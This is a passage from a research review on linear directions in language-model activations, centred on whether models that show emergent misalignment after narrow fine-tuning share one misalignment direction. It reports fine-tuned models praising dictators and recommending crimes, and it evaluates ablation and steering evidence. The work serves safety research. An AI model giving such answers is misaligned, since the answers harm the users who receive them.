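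The concept "unknown" followed the same pattern. Transferred probes kept 82% to 92% of the separation, while transferred steering vectors had 30% to 79% of the effect on abstention that the target's own vectors had.

Other groups had already used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models. In most of the studies that Sadeghi and Becker review, researchers transferred one kind of direction and judged it by the behaviour it produced in the target model. One group transferred both probes and steering vectors but tested them on different pairs of models, so the results could not show which transferred better.

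It is still unclear whether the directions that change a concept differ more between the models than the directions that read it, because the map may lose part of the steering vector. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. One way to measure the loss would be to map a model's steering vector to the other model and back, then steer the original model with the result. If the vector kept only 70% of its original effect, a transferred vector that reached 65% would be close to the best that such maps allow.

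## A worked case: the claimed common direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a language model acquires from fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the models sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or gave other misaligned answers. Misaligned answers made up 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

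If all these models become misaligned along the same direction in activation space, a single detector or intervention might work on all of them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues claimed in 2025 to have found such a direction, and later studies have tested the claim using several of the methods described so far.

### The original evidence

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned one released model on different datasets, using low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and train a small update to them. They extracted a difference-of-means direction from each fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the pairwise cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers.

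Later papers describe the extraction in two ways. Nadaf describes it as a contrast between each fine-tuned model and the model it started from, while Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe it as a difference of means over the fine-tuned model's own activations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use the second kind of contrast, subtracting the average activation over aligned responses from the average over misaligned responses to the same prompts. The two contrasts aren't equivalent, because a contrast between models also includes everything else that fine-tuning changed, such as the length or tone of the answers.

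Soligo and colleagues also ablated the direction, removing the activations' component along it. Ablating the direction extracted from layer 24 at every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Ablating the same direction also reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in models fine-tuned on other data with other adapter settings. These results are much stronger evidence than the cosines alone, although Soligo and colleagues note that misalignment could still have a more complex, multidimensional representation.

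### What the adapter writes and what later layers do with it

A rank-one adapter can add only multiples of a single vector to the activations. In one of Soligo and colleagues' models, this vector had a cosine of 0.04 with the misalignment direction, so only 0.16% of its squared length lay along that direction. Removing this component from the adapter's update reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%.

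Ablating the direction from the activations at every layer had removed nearly all of the misalignment, so the direction seems to matter even though most of the misalignment remained after editing the adapter's update. Both results make sense if later layers convert what the adapter writes into a change along the misalignment direction. Editing the update removes only what the adapter writes directly along that direction, while ablation at every layer also removes what later layers add. The downstream difference vectors support this explanation, since they converged to a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Nadaf interprets these results as evidence that the adapter and the direction are coupled, and Soligo and colleagues likewise concluded that the adapter needs the direction to cause misalignment.

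The drop from 17% to 13% is weak evidence by itself. A rate of 0.25% suggests about 400 answers per condition, and at that sample size a four-point difference is only 1.6 standard errors.

### Models trained on code

In all three harmful-advice datasets, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. Li and colleagues therefore extracted directions from models fine-tuned on other formats: insecure code, unpopular aesthetic preferences (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos), and versions of the medical and aesthetic sets rewritten as code. For example, a question about eligibility for blood donation became a request to complete a function that determines eligibility.

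| Starting model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
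| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

They then tested two directions on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before ablation. Ablating the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28%.

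### Applying the checks

The results differ between the narrow claim that models trained on harmful advice share a direction and the broad claim that models trained on code share it too.

| Check | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | Similar cosines within other starting models | Fails in the one starting model tested with insecure code |
| Shared data format | Format not ruled out as the cause | Fails |
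| Null for the cosine | Passes against random adapters | Cosines mostly low or negative |
| Ceiling for the cosine | Matters little, since the cosines are high | Not reported |
| Cross-decoding | Untested | Untested |
| Intervention | Passes | Fails in one test without a random control |

The compared models all started from one checkpoint, which was reasonable because a direct cosine comparison needs models with the same coordinates. But the high cosines then show only that different datasets change that checkpoint in similar ways. Li and colleagues found nearly the same cosines between advice-trained Olmo models, so the result isn't specific to the original model. There is also some evidence of transfer between checkpoints. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which a direction was moved to a checkpoint that shared only pretraining with the one it came from, and it caused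 more misalignment there than a random direction did.

In the Qwen results, the cosine similarity was 0.80 when the content changed but the format stayed conversational, and 0.46 when the content stayed medical but the format changed. Shared data format therefore seems to account for much of the similarity that Soligo and colleagues found.

Format could also make the code-derived directions look more different than they are. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models fine-tuned on insecure code give answers to ordinary questions that are both more harmful and more code-like. If the misaligned answers contain more code than the aligned ones, the difference of means will include a component for code, which would lower the cosine between that direction and a medical one.

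Cosines of 0.8 are much higher than expected for random directions, but Nadaf used a stricter null. After removing a common component from the activation shifts in the three published advice-trained models, Nadaf still measured a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Random adapters haven't been trained, though, so they can't show how similar the shifts would be after fine-tuning on harmless advice. They might be quite similar. In another of Nadaf's experiments, a mixture of harmless data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2, almost as much as the 128.2 for a harmful mixture. A judge model rated only 1.0% of the answers as misaligned after harmless training and 26.9% after harmful training, so the log-probability measure had detected a large change unrelated to actual misbehaviour. Directions from several harmless-advice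 models would be a better null for the cosine.

Li and colleagues report no split-half agreements, so their low cosines have no measured ceiling. But noise is unlikely to explain the value of −0.04 in Olmo. If the noise is independent, the cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions implies that the medical direction has a split-half agreement of at least 0.59 (0.77 squared). If the true cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions were 0.8, noise could reduce it to 0.02, the highest value at any layer, only if the code direction were almost pure noise, with a split-half agreement of about 0.001.

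The later studies concentrate on angles and interventions and leave out cross-decoding, which would apply a probe trained on one fine-tuned model to the answers of another. This test should be possible because both models started with the same coordinates, though the probe could also fail because fine-tuning had moved those coordinates apart.

Li and colleagues did run a related test within single models. They appended random tokens to eight questions and checked whether the activations' projection onto the model's own misalignment direction predicted the resulting change in harmfulness. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. For paraphrased questions, it was between 0.15 and 0.24. These correlations come from averages over groups of prompts, so predictions for individual prompts would probably be worse. Misalignment directions extracted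 this way are therefore not reliable detectors.

The narrow version of the claim has the strongest support from intervention experiments. Besides the original ablations, Haseeb and Tahir found common components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on advice. They ranked the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) by how far each one moved the activations toward the model's misalignment direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three of the top five were the same in all three models.

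Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave rates of 55.3%, 42.6% and 33.5% in the same three models. The three common heads were also partly interchangeable: swapping them between models preserved an average of 59% to 119% of their effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts, and all the answers used to find the directions came from the medical model, which may exaggerate the similarity.

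A fall in the overall rate of misalignment doesn't show that the same behaviours disappeared in every model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different rates of each kind. Reporting the effect of an ablation on each behaviour would show whether the direction controls the same behaviours in each model.

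Ablating the code direction failed to reduce misalignment as the broad version predicts, whatever caused the rise from 4.48% to 15.28%. The rise itself is hard to interpret. The code direction is nearly orthogonal to the medical one, so removing it takes away at most 1% of the medical direction's squared length. The increase must therefore come from something else along the code direction. Li and colleagues counted only answers that were both misaligned and coherent, so ablation could have raised the rate by making misaligned answers more coherent. It could also have weakened the model's safety training. They report no random-direction control, so the increase may not be specific to the code direction.

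### The strongest remaining case for each side

Defenders of a common direction can argue that the models share a representation of a reckless speaker, and that the code-derived directions mix this representation with features of code. Nadaf provides the best evidence for this. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical text under system prompts that described the writer as reckless or cautious. Nadaf then used the differences in activation to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. The medicine and code subspaces had an overlap of 0.479, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

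Adding a version of this subspace to the original model's activations caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Projecting out the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. A structure that existed before fine-tuning can therefore cause broad misalignment, and the model may need it to learn this behaviour.

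There are three reasons for caution. First, the overlap between domains partly reflects wording, because the prompts describing the writer shared a carrier sentence. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, although most of the reckless-speaker subspace lay outside the style subspace. Second, projecting out the reckless-speaker subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character. Third, Nadaf's causal tests used models trained on harmful advice. Training this model on insecure code produced misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more than training on the educational version of the same code, so the experiments do not settle the disputed case.

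Critics can argue that misalignment generalises differently for each dataset, and that similar datasets produce similar directions. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt's activation in the original model lay from the average activation for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to this average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona for every prompt.

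Harmful behaviour can be more specific than we would expect from a general misalignment direction. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on acceptable uses of sex-based selection, such as animal breeding. The models then gave misaligned answers to 29% to 51% of questions about gender equality, but to at most 2% of those on the standard test for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code, however, does cause broad misalignment.

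The correlation with distance is also less decisive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and show the layer with the strongest correlation, and both choices make the relationship look stronger. Distance predicts where misalignment appears, but not which direction the activations move. If fine-tuning moved the activations for every prompt in the same direction, but moved them further for prompts near the training data, the correlation would look the same.

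To decide between the two accounts, one could fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful advice and another on insecure code until both were clearly misaligned. The directions would have to come from prose answers to the same questions, so that code-like answers couldn't make them differ. If the cosine approached its ceiling and each direction reduced misalignment in both models much more than random directions did, the broad version of the claim would hold up. If each direction worked only in its own model, the critics' account would be much stronger.
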